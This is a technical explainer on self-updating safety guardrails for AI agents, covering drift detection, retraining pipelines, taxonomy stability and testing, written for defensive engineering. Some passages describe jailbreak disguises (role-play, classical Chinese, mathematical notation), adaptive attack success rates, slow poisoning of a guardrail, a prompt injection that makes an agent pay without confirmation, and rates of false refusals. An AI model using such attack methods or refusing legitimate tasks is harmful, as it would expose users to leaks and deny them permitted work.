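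Overall averages can hide a dangerous change. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses five kinds of monitor for a system that detects toxic comments. They track the general wording of comments, attacks on people's identity, the model's uncertainty, the toxicity it predicts, and the toxic comments it misses. An alarm from any monitor triggers retraining on a mix of likely misses, likely false blocks and uncertain cases. In tests, this raised the share of toxic comments caught from 84.5% to 87.8% on later comments from the same source, and from 71.1% to 85.2% on a different dataset.

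The separate monitors show where to look, but they also create more chances for a false alarm. The five kinds use seven thresholds in total. If each threshold had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would trigger falsely about 30% of the time.

The monitor for missed comments can also mislead, because it measures misses as a share of all comments. That share rises when toxic comments become more common, even if the detector is as good as before. If a detector misses one harmful case in ten, and harmful cases rise from 2% to 6% of traffic, misses rise from 0.2% to 0.6% of traffic. The company should therefore track the share of harmful actions that it misses as well as the total.

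### ADWIN

A company could compare this month with last month, but it would have to guess how far back to look. A short period gives noisy averages, and a long one mixes old conditions with new. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed a detector called ADWIN that adjusts the period itself. It works as follows:

1. Add the newest value to a window of recent values. For example, a harmful action counts as 1 and a permitted one as 0.
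2. Divide the window into an older part and a newer part, trying each possible dividing point.
3. Compare the averages of the two parts. If they differ by more than a threshold, report a change and drop old values.
4. Repeat until no dividing point shows a large enough difference.

The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change. If the two parts have n₀ and n₁ values, and the whole window has n, the threshold is

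ε = √(ln(4/δ′) / 2m), where m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) and δ′ = δ/n

Here δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. The formula comes from the Hoeffding bound, as the margin for splits does, and it holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1.

Suppose 20 of the company's last 1,000 actions were harmful (2%), and 60 of the next 1,000 are harmful (6%). With δ at 0.05, m is 500 and δ′ is 0.000025, so the threshold is √(11.98/1,000), or about 0.11. The harmful rate rose by 0.04, so ADWIN raises no alarm even though harmful actions have tripled.

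A second formula uses the variance of the values, σ², which is small when harmful actions are rare:

ε = √((2/m) σ² ln(2/δ′)) + (2/3m) ln(2/δ′)

The overall harm rate is 4%, so σ² is 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.0384. The threshold falls to about 0.057, which is still too high to trigger an alarm. In *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, Bifet and Gavaldà print the first formula with m twice as large, which gives a threshold of 0.077 and also triggers no alarm.

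The rise is unlikely to be noise. In a standard test for comparing two proportions, a gap this large would occur by chance about five times in a million, well below even ADWIN's strict δ′ of 25 in a million. ADWIN misses the rise because its formulas have to hold for almost any data, so they require more evidence than this case needs.

To detect a rise from 2% to 6%, the company needs about 1,850 old cases and as many new ones under the variance-based formula, or about 8,850 of each under the first formula. If it has a longer history of 10,000 old cases at 2%, it needs only about 800 new ones under the variance-based formula.

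Whether the alarm goes off also depends on the detector's version and settings. Some versions of ADWIN check far fewer dividing points and divide δ by the natural logarithm of n instead of by n. In the example, this lowers the variance-based threshold to 0.037, which is low enough to trigger the alarm. With δ at 0.002, the default in R Documentation's *ADWIN method*, the threshold would be 0.049 and there would be no alarm. A company should therefore record the exact version and settings of its detector, and test it on an artificial rise of the size it wants to detect.

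For a few thousand reviewed actions a year, a planned monthly comparison is probably better than ADWIN. If the company compares 30 categories every month, it makes 360 comparisons a year. Keeping the total false-alarm rate at 5% then requires a p-value threshold of about 0.00014 for each comparison. The rise from 2% to 6% would easily meet that threshold. ADWIN is more useful for high-volume signals that the company checks continuously.

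Both methods assume that cases are independent. If 40 of the 60 harmful actions came from one hijacked account, the company has seen 21 separate incidents, up from 20. It needs to deal with the account, but it has little evidence of a wider change.

### When labels arrive late

According to *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023), detectors such as ADWIN typically monitor a model's error rate, which requires costly true labels. Detectors that examine only the inputs can flag a change in the mix of requests at once, but they can't detect that an action has become harmful under a new rule.

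Late labels can also make the rate of harmful actions appear to change. Suppose 20 of this month's 1,000 actions are harmful, the usual 2%. Staff report all 20 quickly because leaks cause complaints, but reviewers have confirmed only 300 of the 980 permitted actions. Among the labelled actions, 20 of 320 are harmful, or just over 6%. A detector that uses only finished labels would indicate that the rate had tripled, although it is still 2%.

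The company can avoid this by comparing months only after reviewers have had the same amount of time to label each one. It can also have reviewers immediately label a small random sample of actions, including blocked ones, to get an early estimate without the bias.

Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes for immediate true labels in live use, such as delayed reviews, weaker automatic labels and disagreement between models. Their experiments had immediate true labels, so they don't show how well the substitutes work. A substitute signal is a good reason to review more cases, but it doesn't justify adding a new category until reviewers have labeled those cases.

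### Attackers who respond to the guardrail

An attacker who keeps trying can defeat a guardrail that looks strong against a fixed set of attacks. Le and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using 100 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 98 requests without a defence, on all 100 with Llama Guard 3 and on 93 with SafeHarbor. With Self-Evolving Defense it succeeded on 10, and those successes took a median of 11.5 attempts, compared with 3 for the undefended agent.

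Attackers who adapt to new rules make trends hard to interpret. Suppose a company adds a strict rule for sending data to new recipients, and attempted leaks to new recipients fall from 6% of actions to 2%. The rule may have deterred attackers, or they may now be sending data through recipients the company knows. The company can't tell which from that category's count alone. It also needs a random sample of allowed actions from the whole taxonomy to find harms that have moved to other categories.

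Attackers can also try to influence what the guardrail learns. If software automatically treats recent traffic as normal, an attacker could gradually send harmless variations until a later attack no longer looked unusual. Ming and colleagues keep a person at the start of each update, partly because this makes their system harder to poison.

### Growing a replacement branch

Once a detector reports a change, the company could delete the affected branch and start again, but it would then have no tested rules while it collected new cases. Bifet and Gavaldà, in *Adaptive Learning from Evolving Data Streams* (2009), describe a safer way, which they call a Hoeffding Adaptive Tree:

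1. Each category in the tree keeps up-to-date statistics and has its own change detector.
2. When a detector reports a change, the software starts an alternative branch at that point, using the distinction that now looks best.
3. The old branch continues to make decisions while new labelled cases train both branches.
4. The software replaces the old branch only if the alternative becomes more accurate.

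A false alarm therefore uses some computing time but doesn't change any verdicts unless the alternative also performs better in the comparison. An earlier method, CVFDT, also grows alternative branches, but on a fixed schedule. By default, it looks for better distinctions every 10,000 examples, trains an alternative on the next 9,000 and tests it on the 1,000 after that.

Bifet and Gavaldà compared the two on 400,000 artificial examples, about 10% of which had wrong labels. The table gives error rates for different intervals between changes.

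| Examples between changes | Adaptive tree with ADWIN | CVFDT, best window | CVFDT, worst window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 17.0% | 19.5% |
| 10,000 | 15.4% | 15.7% | 17.2% |
| 100,000 | 14.7% | 14.8% | 17.1% |

The adaptive tree did only slightly better than CVFDT with its best window size. But that size was different each time (100,000, 1,000 and 10,000 examples), and a company wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

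The theory promises much less at the scale of the office company. For one variant of these trees, Bifet and Gavaldà give a limit on how long detection takes after an abrupt change:

8 ln(4t₀/δ) / (e₂ − e₁)²

Here t₀ is the number of cases before the change, and e₁ and e₂ are the error rates before and after it. If errors rise from 20% to 30% after 10,000 cases, with δ at 0.05, the limit is about 10,900 further cases. Detection would normally be faster, but a company with 600 reviewed actions can't rely on this guarantee.

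The company can still copy the main idea, a form of shadow testing, by keeping the old branch in force until a replacement has done better on the same cases. But it should give severe harms more weight in that comparison, as in pruning. The test should also include old examples of severe and seasonal harms, because a comparison on recent cases alone would favour a branch that no longer covers last spring's payroll fraud.

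### How Sangfor finds and learns new threats

Sangfor's system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), has been in production since April 2026. It distinguishes new jailbreak techniques, which disguise familiar harms, from harms that the guardrail has never learned. Staff collect new techniques from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. Customers also report most new harms, but the system searches for others in live traffic:

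1. It converts each conversation into an embedding and finds the ten nearest examples in the training data.
2. The novelty score is the average distance to those ten, where distance means 1 minus the cosine similarity.
3. The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training examples' own scores, each measured against the rest of the training data.
4. It groups these conversations into clusters, and staff review each cluster that reaches 30 members.

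The score rises with distance from known cases, so it avoids the problem with SafeHarbor's printed formula, which can score typical cases higher than unusual ones. The threshold alone would still produce many false alarms, because about 1% of conversations would exceed it even if live traffic matched the training data. The minimum cluster size filters out scattered oddities, and staff deal with harmless trends. A company that copies this design should also set a time limit for each cluster, because unrelated cases could slowly add up to 30.

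When staff confirm a threat, they write a description of it, including the boundary between harmful and permitted cases. Language models use this description to generate the roughly 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new harm, every harmless example is on the same topic as the harmful ones, so the guardrail can't succeed by blocking the whole topic.

The system then runs the current guardrail eight times on each example. It keeps every example the guardrail gets wrong even once or is unsure about, plus a sample of the easy ones. The easy ones matter because errors within a category tend to go in one direction. For instance, the original guardrail caught only 43% of gambling cases and wrongly blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests. When Ming and colleagues trained on the difficult gambling examples alone, the new guardrail wrongly blocked 8.8% of harmless cases, compared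 with 1.5% when they included the easy ones.

Each new version starts from the base model and trains on the retained examples from all rounds, so Sangfor can discard a bad update without leaving traces in the next one. The release rule uses F1 scores out of 100:

- If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new examples.
- If it is at least 95, and no earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points since the last version, the update can go live.
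- In any other case, the system runs a further round of corrective training and tests again.

After a second failure, staff take over. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process.

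Ming and colleagues report results for six of these threats. They also tested AdaptiveGuard, a guardrail that updates itself when it detects unusual prompts.

| Threat | Type | Original guardrail | AdaptiveGuard | SESG after six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | New disguise | 72.7 | 93.6 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | New harm | 21.6 | 18.8 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | New harm | 61.0 | 70.1 | 99.2 |
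| Help with gambling | New harm | 52.4 | 86.4 | 98.2 |
| Role-play framing | New disguise | 84.1 | 94.5 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | New disguise | 58.0 | 92.5 | 97.0 |

The gains are large, but the test sets exaggerate them somewhat. They include harmful cases that the deployed guardrail had let through and harmless ones that it had wrongly blocked, which lowers the original scores. The test set for dangerous safety advice is also small, with 128 harmful cases and 56 harmless ones. A guardrail that blocked everything would score 82 on it. SESG's score of 99.2 is good but imprecise, since it corresponds to two errors in 184 cases.

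SESG's success also provides little evidence about how to reorganise a taxonomy. Its ten broad harm categories stay fixed, and each "new harm" it learns is a more specific scenario within one of them.

The release rule compares each version only with the one before, so a score could drop by 5 points in every round and still pass. The score for classical Chinese rewriting was 96.7 after the first round, so it could have fallen to 71.7 after five more. It actually slipped to 95.2 by the fourth version and then recovered to 96.2. Across all six threats, the largest drop in a single round was 0.8 points. Sangfor could catch a gradual decline by also comparing each version with the best earlier score for each threat.

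### Unusual cases and harmful cases

AdaptiveGuard failed on two of the new harms because of how it detects change. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a prompt is from the typical safe and unsafe prompts in the training data. If the prompt is too far from both, the system treats it as a new attack and makes a small update to the classifier. But false claims about territory and dangerous safety advice look like ordinary text, so the detector did not flag them and the classifier never learned them. The detector did flag some of the gambling cases.

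The original tests could not have revealed this, because every new attack in them was a familiar harm in an unusual form. Yang, Fu and colleagues made the attacks by disguising 1,050 unsafe prompts with ten known techniques. The detector found 95.5% of these attacks, and the classifier typically needed only two updates to reach its best performance on a technique. Because all the unusual prompts were harmful, the tests also don't show how often the system would learn to block harmless requests in an unusual format.

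False alarms would be a bigger problem in real traffic than in the test, where more than half the prompts were attacks. The reported precision of 96.8% implies that the detector flagged about 3.5% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the detector would raise about 36 false alarms for each attack it found. A system that updates itself after every alarm would then learn mostly from harmless prompts.

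Another way to find new attacks is to look at their effects. Piet and colleagues built a second detector that starts with prompts that produced a harmful response. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, combines it with ten other harmful requests, and checks how many different kinds of harm result. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, this detector missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some new types of attack that the retrained detector missed. The office company could similarly monitor whether confidential files have reached people who shouldn't have them, even if the email looked ordinary.

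### Whether to adapt or freeze

Even if a threat is real, letting the guardrail keep revising its rules may do more harm than good. In the tests of Self-Evolving Defense mentioned under pruning, adaptive attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% with frozen policies and 9.4% with evolving ones. Frozen policies therefore cut attack success by 10 percentage points. Continued learning cut it by another 4, but lowered success on benign tasks from 64.7% to 63.1%. The attack and benign results come from different benchmarks and different models, so the company can't treat them as the exact benefit and harm of one decision.

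The difference in successful attacks is also uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 320 harmful requests, of which 43 succeeded against the frozen policies and 30 against the evolving ones. If the two runs were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The evidence that the frozen policies help at all is much stronger, because 43 attacks succeeded against them, compared with 75 against the undefended agent.

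Bad policies can still cause false refusals after they are frozen. When Le and colleagues applied 14 frozen policies, learned from just 11 harmful episodes, to AgentHarm's benign tasks, unnecessary refusals rose from 0% to 5.1%. In a second transfer test, with 40 policies and 250 harmless prompts, the share that the agent answered fell only from 97.6% to 96.0%. The larger library had a smaller effect, so the number of policies is a poor guide to how many false refusals they will cause. The similarity between the harmful and permitted tasks probably matters more, since AgentHarm's benign tasks are close counterparts of its harmful ones.

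The choice depends on how much harm a missed attack would do in the company's work, compared with a false block. As a rough example, suppose the agent handles 10,000 tasks a month, of which 100 are attacks, and both of Le and colleagues' results hold for this agent. Evolving policies would stop 4 more attacks than frozen ones but block about 158 more legitimate tasks, or roughly 40 for each extra attack stopped. If a missed leak is five times as bad as a false block, the company should freeze the policies. A password leak could easily be more than 40 times as bad, so in that case the company should let the guardrail keep learning and have reviewers check the legitimate tasks it stops.

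## Reorganising the categories without unsettling past decisions

A company that lets its guardrail keep learning will sometimes need to move existing cases from one category to another. Each move can change verdicts or disrupt incident counts. Some moves are based on new evidence, but others happen only because incidents arrived in a particular order or because a few cases determined the choice between two equally sensible category trees.

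### How the order of cases shapes the tree

Suppose the office agent causes three leaks by emailing a payroll file to a stranger, emailing the staff directory to a stranger, and posting the staff directory on a public website. Each leak's embedding can be drawn as an arrow, and the similarity of two leaks is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If the arrows point to 0°, 50° and 100° respectively, neighbouring leaks have a similarity of 0.64, while the first and third have a similarity of −0.17.

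The software takes the cases one at a time. A case joins the nearest category if its similarity to the category's centre is at least 0.5, which means an angle of 60° or less, and otherwise starts a new one. When the leaks arrive in the order 0°, 50°, 100°, the 50° leak joins the 0° leak, and their shared centre moves to 25°. The 100° leak is 75° from that centre, a similarity of 0.26, so it starts its own category. When the order is reversed, the 50° leak joins the 100° leak instead.

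| Order of arrival | Resulting categories |
|---|---|
| 0°, 50°, 100° or 50°, 0°, 100° | Both emails together, website post alone |
| 100°, 50°, 0° or 50°, 100°, 0° | Payroll email alone, both directory leaks together |
| 0°, 100°, 50° or 100°, 0°, 50° | A tie, because the directory email is equally close to both categories |

One grouping sorts the leaks by method and the other by file. Both are sensible, and nothing in the three cases favours either.

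SafeHarbor also processes cases in sequence, with the same threshold of 0.5. Its rule-writing model always picks the most probable word, but this makes the result repeatable only when the cases arrive in the same order. Even then, the result may vary in live use, because Liu and colleagues run updates in parallel. They lock a category while one update changes it, which prevents collisions but doesn't determine which update goes first.

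The grouping can also affect verdicts. SafeHarbor's search picks the most similar clusters and takes only one leaf from each. Under the printed formula, the second case in a cluster always gets its own leaf. A new request that resembles both emails will therefore retrieve only one of their rules if the emails share a cluster, but can retrieve both if they don't. So the grouping can change which rules the judging model receives for the same request, even if the text of every rule stays the same.

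Order matters in another way for Self-Evolving Defense, because a policy learned from one failure can prevent the next. When Le and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on 100 harmful requests, the earliest requests succeeded while the library was still empty, and only a few isolated ones succeeded later. In a different order, different requests would probably have succeeded, and the system would have learned from different failures. To test for this, a company has to run the agent again with the requests reordered, because shuffling its log of past failures would not show which other requests could have succeeded.

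### How little it takes to change a tree

Ordinary decision trees are unstable even when the software sees all the data at once. In *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning*, Dwyer and Holte (2007) used the C4.5 algorithm to build a tree from 106 examples of medical data, then added one more and rebuilt it. The second tree had nearly twice as many decision points, and only one path from top to bottom used the same tests in both trees.

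Such changes can make users lose trust in a system. *Technical Note: Bias and the Quantification of Stability* (Turney, 1995) describes engineers who used decision trees to find out why a manufacturing process had low yields. They had good reason to think the causes were fairly constant, but each batch of data produced a radically different tree. They lost confidence in the trees, even though the predictions were accurate.

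The usual cause is that two splits perform almost equally well. Li and Belford (2002), in *Instability of decision tree classification algorithms*, measure how close they are by the smallest change in the data that could reverse their ranking. Suppose the office company could also divide its 600 actions by type of file, with 178 harmful actions among the 250 involving confidential files and 62 among the other 350. That split would make 134 errors, against 130 for the recipient split. If the software ranks splits by errors, five more harmful messages that send confidential files to known recipients would put the file split ahead. The project-code split makes 240 errors, so it would need at least 111 additional cases to rank above the recipient split. In a dissertation with the same title, Li (2001) treats this kind of sensitivity as a sign of how long a rule is likely to last.

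The choice of which actions to label also affects stability. Dwyer and Holte tested five ways of choosing examples on 16 data sets, comparing the trees each method produced from 25 different starting samples per data set. The most stable method used a committee of ten trees and requested labels where they disagreed most. Its average rank for structural stability across runs was 1.75 out of 5, where 1 is best. Random choice ranked 4.47, and requesting labels where a single tree's prediction was uncertain ranked 4.13. The company should be careful about letting its current tree decide what reviewers label next, because an accident in that tree can affect the data used to build its replacement. A drawback of the committee method is that the trees it produced had 38% more leaves than those from random choice.

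Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, looked for trees that would change little when new data arrived. Their method works as follows:

1. Train many trees on part of the data, using different random samples and settings.
2. Train many more on all the data.
3. Measure how far each tree in the second batch is, on average, from the trees in the first.
4. Keep the trees for which no alternative is at least as good on both accuracy and stability and better on one, and choose among them.

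One example used decision trees to predict whether tumours would return in sarcoma patients, training first on half the data and then on all of it. Ordinary retraining reduced the tree from five features to two and from four levels to two. The stable method kept the same features and moved only one threshold, by about 7% of its range. The distance between the old and new trees was 11.21% of the maximum with ordinary retraining and 0.18% with the stable method. A distance of 11.21% is large, since trees whose thresholds had moved at random by half their range were only about 12.5% apart.

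Bertsimas and Digalakis tested the method on six health data sets with between 569 and 35,954 patients. The most stable tree was on average 38% closer to the earlier trees than the most accurate one was. Its area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a tree scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.76 instead of 0.80. But the most stable tree had a higher average score than an ordinary cross-validated tree on three of the six data sets, so choosing a stable tree may reduce performance less than the drop from 0.80 to 0.76 suggests.

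### Measuring a reorganisation

A company needs at least three measures, because a revision can leave one unchanged while another moves a great deal.

Verdict churn, the share of cases whose verdict changes, is the simplest measure of how much a reorganisation unsettles past decisions. Dwyer and Holte instead measure agreement, which is 1 minus churn.

The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings of the same cases. It looks at every pair of cases and checks whether the pair shares a category in both groupings:

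index = (S − E) / (M − E)

Here S is the number of pairs that share a category in both groupings, A is the number that share one in the old grouping, and B is the number that share one in the new grouping. M is the average of A and B. E is the value of S expected by chance, which is A × B divided by the total number of pairs. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

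Suppose 100 cases are split evenly between two categories, and a revision replaces these with two new categories, each containing 25 cases from each old one. The 100 cases form 4,950 pairs. A and B are both 2,450, so M is 2,450 and E is about 1,212.6. S is 4 × 300, or 1,200. The index is therefore −12.6 / 1,237.4, or about −0.01, which means the new categories match the old ones no better than a random grouping would. Churn is still zero if every case keeps its verdict.

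The index has a weakness that matters for incident reports. The table compares this revision with two milder ones.

| Revision of two categories of 50 | Adjusted Rand index | Can the company recover the old counts from the new ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Each new category takes 25 cases from each old one | −0.01 | No |
| One category splits into two of 25 | 0.75 | Yes, by adding the two together |
| Five cases move from one category to the other | 0.81 | No |

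The clean split scores lower than the five moves, although it does no damage to the records. The company should therefore calculate the index separately for the report headings and for the leaves. For the headings, a clean split leaves the index at 1, while cases that move between headings lower it.

The third measure is the distance between the trees themselves. Dwyer and Holte estimate the share of cases that two trees classify by the same set of tests and with the same verdict. This is strict, because one extra test makes two leaves count as different. Bertsimas and Digalakis instead match the leaves of one tree with the most similar leaves of the other, then add up the remaining differences in conditions and verdicts.

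The company's recipient-first and file-first trees block the same messages, and the blocking leaf is identical in both. Each of the other two leaves differs from its match in half the values of one feature, so each adds 0.5 to the distance, for a total of 1. Under one weighting that Bertsimas and Digalakis suggest, the maximum for trees with two levels is 32. The distance is therefore about 3% of the maximum, while churn is zero.

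That calculation needs features with definite values. If a language model interprets the categories instead, the company can match leaves by the cases they share and report the percentage of cases outside the matched pairs. That percentage is 50% in the first row of the table, 25% in the second and 5% in the third. Repeating the calculation at each level of the tree would show whether the change is in the leaves or higher up.

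### Repairing a tree

Researchers have developed several ways for software to correct an early choice, and each has a different cost.

The computer scientist Paul Utgoff developed a way to revise a decision tree's splits as new cases arrive. Each category keeps counts for every candidate distinction. When a different distinction becomes the best one, the software moves it up from the branches below and rearranges them to fit. The result is the tree that the same learner would have built from all the cases at once, so the order of arrival doesn't matter as long as the software breaks ties by a fixed rule. But the software has to store old cases, and a change near the top can force it to rework everything below. The method also doesn't make the tree less sensitive to the data. If one new example would nearly double the size of a tree built from scratch, it will nearly double the size of the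 revised tree too.

COBWEB, a program that Douglas Fisher introduced in 1987, groups cases without using labels. At each level, it considers putting a new case in an existing category, creating a category for it, merging two categories, or "splitting" a category by replacing it with its subcategories. It picks the option that makes the features of cases most predictable from their categories.

Merging and removing categories can undo some bad early choices, but it can't settle how to group the three leaks in the example. The two groupings are mirror images, so they get equal scores on any measure based only on the angles, and the software has no basis for switching between them. The company would have to supply its own preference, such as grouping leaks by file before method.

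The Extremely Fast Decision Tree, from 2018, splits earlier than a standard Hoeffding tree, which waits until the best distinction gains sufficiently more information than the second best. In the company's example, splitting on the recipient gains 0.229 bits and splitting on the type of file gains 0.217. With δ at one in ten million and no tie rule, the original formula requires about 57,000 examples to separate them. The faster tree requires the best distinction to be better only than "no split", which takes 154 examples, and it replaces the split later if another one proves sufficiently better.

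Replacing a split deletes the branch below it, so the guardrail loses those leaves until enough cases arrive to grow new ones. The adaptive trees that respond to drift avoid this gap by keeping the old branch until a replacement does better. Early cases still have a lasting influence. The difference between splitting on the recipient and splitting on the type of file is so small that whichever split came first would probably stay for tens of thousands of cases.

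PLASTIC, from 2024, rearranges the branch instead of deleting it. For example, it could turn the recipient-first tree into the file-first tree by swapping the two questions, without changing any verdict. This preserves accuracy during the change but not the incident counts. In a guardrail, it would also create duplicate rules. The leaf for known recipients covers every type of file, so after the swap its rule would have to appear twice, once for ordinary files and once for confidential files sent to known recipients. If staff later edited only one copy, the two would conflict.

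Rearranging categories is riskier still when they are written in ordinary language. A leaf called "unusual recipients" may mean one thing under "payroll" and another under "marketing", so moving it can change its meaning even if its wording stays the same.

### Penalising change

The company can also let the tree change but charge a price for each changed prediction. Blørstad, Lunde and Blaser (2024), in *Stable Update of Regression Trees*, do this for trees that predict numbers. When they retrain a tree, they minimise

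prediction error + γ × (new prediction − old prediction)²

A larger γ keeps the new predictions closer to the old ones. One version uses the same γ for every case, another uses a larger γ where the old tree was more certain, and a third combines the two.

Blørstad and colleagues tested 121 settings on six data sets of 263 to 20,640 rows. They trained a tree on half the training data, updated it using the full training set, and measured how its predictions changed on separate test data. Every setting that penalised change gave more stable predictions than ordinary retraining, and many also gave more accurate ones. The gain in accuracy is plausible because penalising change also discourages the tree from fitting chance patterns in the new data.

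Too strong a penalty can preserve mistakes. Suppose the old tree estimated a harm rate of 40% for the actions in one leaf, and all the cases so far now show 60%. If γ is constant, the new estimate is

(0.60 + γ × 0.40) / (1 + γ)

The estimate is 53% with γ at 0.5 and 47% with γ at 2. If the guardrail blocks actions above 50%, then under the stronger penalty it keeps allowing actions that are harmful more often than not. In a test by Blørstad and colleagues with five successive updates, a setting with strong penalties of both kinds ended up less accurate than ordinary retraining, while the other four settings ended up more accurate.

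The company could therefore set γ to zero for severe harms and for any rule whose meaning has deliberately changed. It would also need to keep all its past data, because the method retrains on everything. The penalty applies only to predictions, so a tree could make nearly the same predictions as before with completely different categories. Blørstad and colleagues didn't measure structural stability.

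### Designs that limit movement

A company can avoid some reorganisation by deciding in advance which parts of the taxonomy may change. *Improving Stability of Decision Trees* (Last, Maimon and Minkov, 2002) describes a method that requires every category at the same level to use the same feature for its next split, and adds significance tests. In the office example, the first level would always be the recipient and the second always the type of file. The method produced more compact and stable models than the methods it was compared with, at reasonable accuracy. But the restriction could be awkward for a guardrail, because the best question about an email may make no sense for a command that deletes files.

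*Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning* (2023) lets the tree's structure vary but builds stability into the learning algorithm, so that small changes in the training data have little effect on the tree. This is useful for trees that split on definite features, but it doesn't directly cover categories that a language model writes.

*AgentDoG* (2026) describes a guardrail from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that classifies unsafe agent runs along three separate dimensions instead of in a single tree. Each run gets one label for the source of the risk, one for how the agent failed and one for the resulting harm. For example, hidden instructions in a document might lead an agent to make a payment without confirmation, which causes a financial loss. The original taxonomy lists 8 sources, 11 kinds of failure and 10 kinds of harm.

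The later version, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), keeps the three dimensions and changes only the narrow categories within them. It adds categories for new kinds of agent, such as one for bypassing approval steps, and makes some existing categories more specific. For coding agents, "unauthorised disclosure" now includes passwords stored in code repositories. The developers made these changes themselves, so AgentDoG is evidence that the layout is workable, but not that software can safely revise it from cases.

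Separate dimensions avoid the problem of which question comes first. If the company labels each message by recipient and separately by type of file, it can count incidents either way, whatever order the guardrail uses for its checks. But fixing only the dimensions doesn't make the counts comparable, because every unsafe run gets one label in each dimension, so each dimension's total is just the number of unsafe runs. To compare quarters, a manager also needs a fixed level of groups between the dimensions and the detailed categories. The original AgentDoG has such a level, which groups the sources of risk into user input, the agent's surroundings, outside tools and the agent's own errors.

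A category can also keep its name while its contents change. If "unauthorised disclosure" starts to include repository passwords in April, the count may rise that month without any change in the agent's behaviour. The company should treat a new definition like a new category, and re-label a sample of old cases to see how much of the rise comes from the definition.

Self-Evolving Defense limits change differently, by leaving a parent policy as it is when it already covers a new case. Le and colleagues do this because the system finds policies by comparing their text with the user's request, so rewording a parent can change which requests it applies to, even if its meaning stays the same. The system can still merge a new policy into an existing one or revise a policy with a poor record.

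### Rules that a model rewrites many times

Each time a language model rewrites a rule, it may drop a condition or broaden a phrase. The next rewrite starts from the damaged text, so small losses add up. Suppose a payroll rule has five conditions, and each rewrite keeps each condition with a probability of 98%. After 20 rewrites, the chance that all five survive is about 13%. The real rate of loss will depend on the model and its instructions.

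One rule that Liu and colleagues print shows how hard such losses would be to spot. The rule, from SafeHarbor's cluster on social engineering (manipulating people into unsafe actions), forbids impersonating others to cause harm or distress. It exempts a mix of activities, including looking up public profiles, sending text messages and writing investigative summaries. The exemption reads as though it came from several merged cases, but Liu and colleagues don't give its history.

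They illustrate the rule with a request to find an unflattering photo of a woman on Instagram and report her to her employer. The judging model correctly blocked the request as harassment. But it involves no impersonation, so the prohibition doesn't clearly cover it, and looking up a public profile is exempt. The verdict seems to have come mostly from the model's own judgment. A weaker model that followed the text more literally might have allowed the request.

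There is little evidence on whether rules get worse with repeated rewriting. Neither AGrail's four-round test nor Liu and colleagues' growth test checks a rule's later versions against the cases used to write its first version.

The company can prevent errors from building up by keeping the original cases and having the model write each new version of the categories from them, not from the previous version. Sangfor similarly retrains its classifier from the base model each time. The company should also test every new version on the old cases.

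### Testing whether the tree is stable

The company can measure how much of its taxonomy depends on chance by building it many times. Suppose it sets aside 150 of its 600 reviewed actions as held-out examples and builds trees from the other 450:

1. Build 20 trees from the same 450 actions in different random orders. Differences between these trees come from the order, apart from any randomness in the language model.
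2. Build 20 more from resamples in the original order. For each resample, draw 450 actions at random, allowing repeats. About 284 different actions will appear in each one. Keep actions from the same incident together.
3. Build a few trees from the original actions in the original order, to measure the language model's own randomness.
4. Run every tree on the 150 held-out actions, and compare each pair of trees within a group. Twenty trees give 190 pairs.
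5. Report verdict churn, the adjusted Rand index and the distance between trees, with the average and the worst pair for each.

If the software merges near-duplicates, repeated actions could confuse it, and the company can instead leave out a random fifth of the actions each time. The 190 pairs are not independent results, because they come from only 20 trees. The held-out set also limits precision. If two trees agree on all 150 of its actions, the company can be 95% sure only that churn is below about 2%.

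The remedy depends on the results. If the shuffled trees differ widely, the company could use a method that doesn't depend on order, or process its cases in batches. If the shuffled trees agree but the resampled ones don't, the company has too few cases to support its finer distinctions, and should prune them or collect more labels. If only the groupings differ, it can keep the verdicts and fix the headings it uses for reports.

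Cost is probably the main obstacle. About 180 of the 450 actions would be harmful, so building 40 SafeHarbor trees would take around 7,200 calls to write rules, plus more for merges. For Self-Evolving Defense, the company would have to run the agent again for each order. Le and colleagues' coding test had 1,424 completed agent runs, so 40 rebuilds on that scale would take 56,960. A company with a small budget could start with five shuffled orders, which give ten pairs to compare and would be enough to reveal severe instability.

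No published experiment on the guardrails discussed here performs this full test. AGrail and EVOLVE report tests with different orders, but not whether the same cases stayed together. The main experiments on SafeHarbor and Self-Evolving Defense, the two systems that grow trees, include neither shuffled orders nor resampled cases. Their results show how well one tree performed, but a company that builds its own with the same method could get a noticeably different tree.

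## Testing a revised taxonomy before it takes effect

Because one method can produce different trees from the same cases, good results for the method don't show that a particular revision is safe. The company has to test the exact version it intends to release. A sensible procedure is:

1. Divide the reviewed actions into a discovery set, which the software uses to propose changes, and held-out examples. Keep variants of one attack in the same set.
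2. Freeze the revision, so that nobody edits it during the test.
3. Check that people can apply any new distinction consistently.
4. Run the old and new versions on the held-out examples, and compare the results with limits set in advance.
5. Run the new version in shadow, where it gives verdicts on live actions but those verdicts have no effect.
6. Let it make real decisions for a small share of traffic, and then for all of it.
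7. Keep the old version ready to restore throughout.

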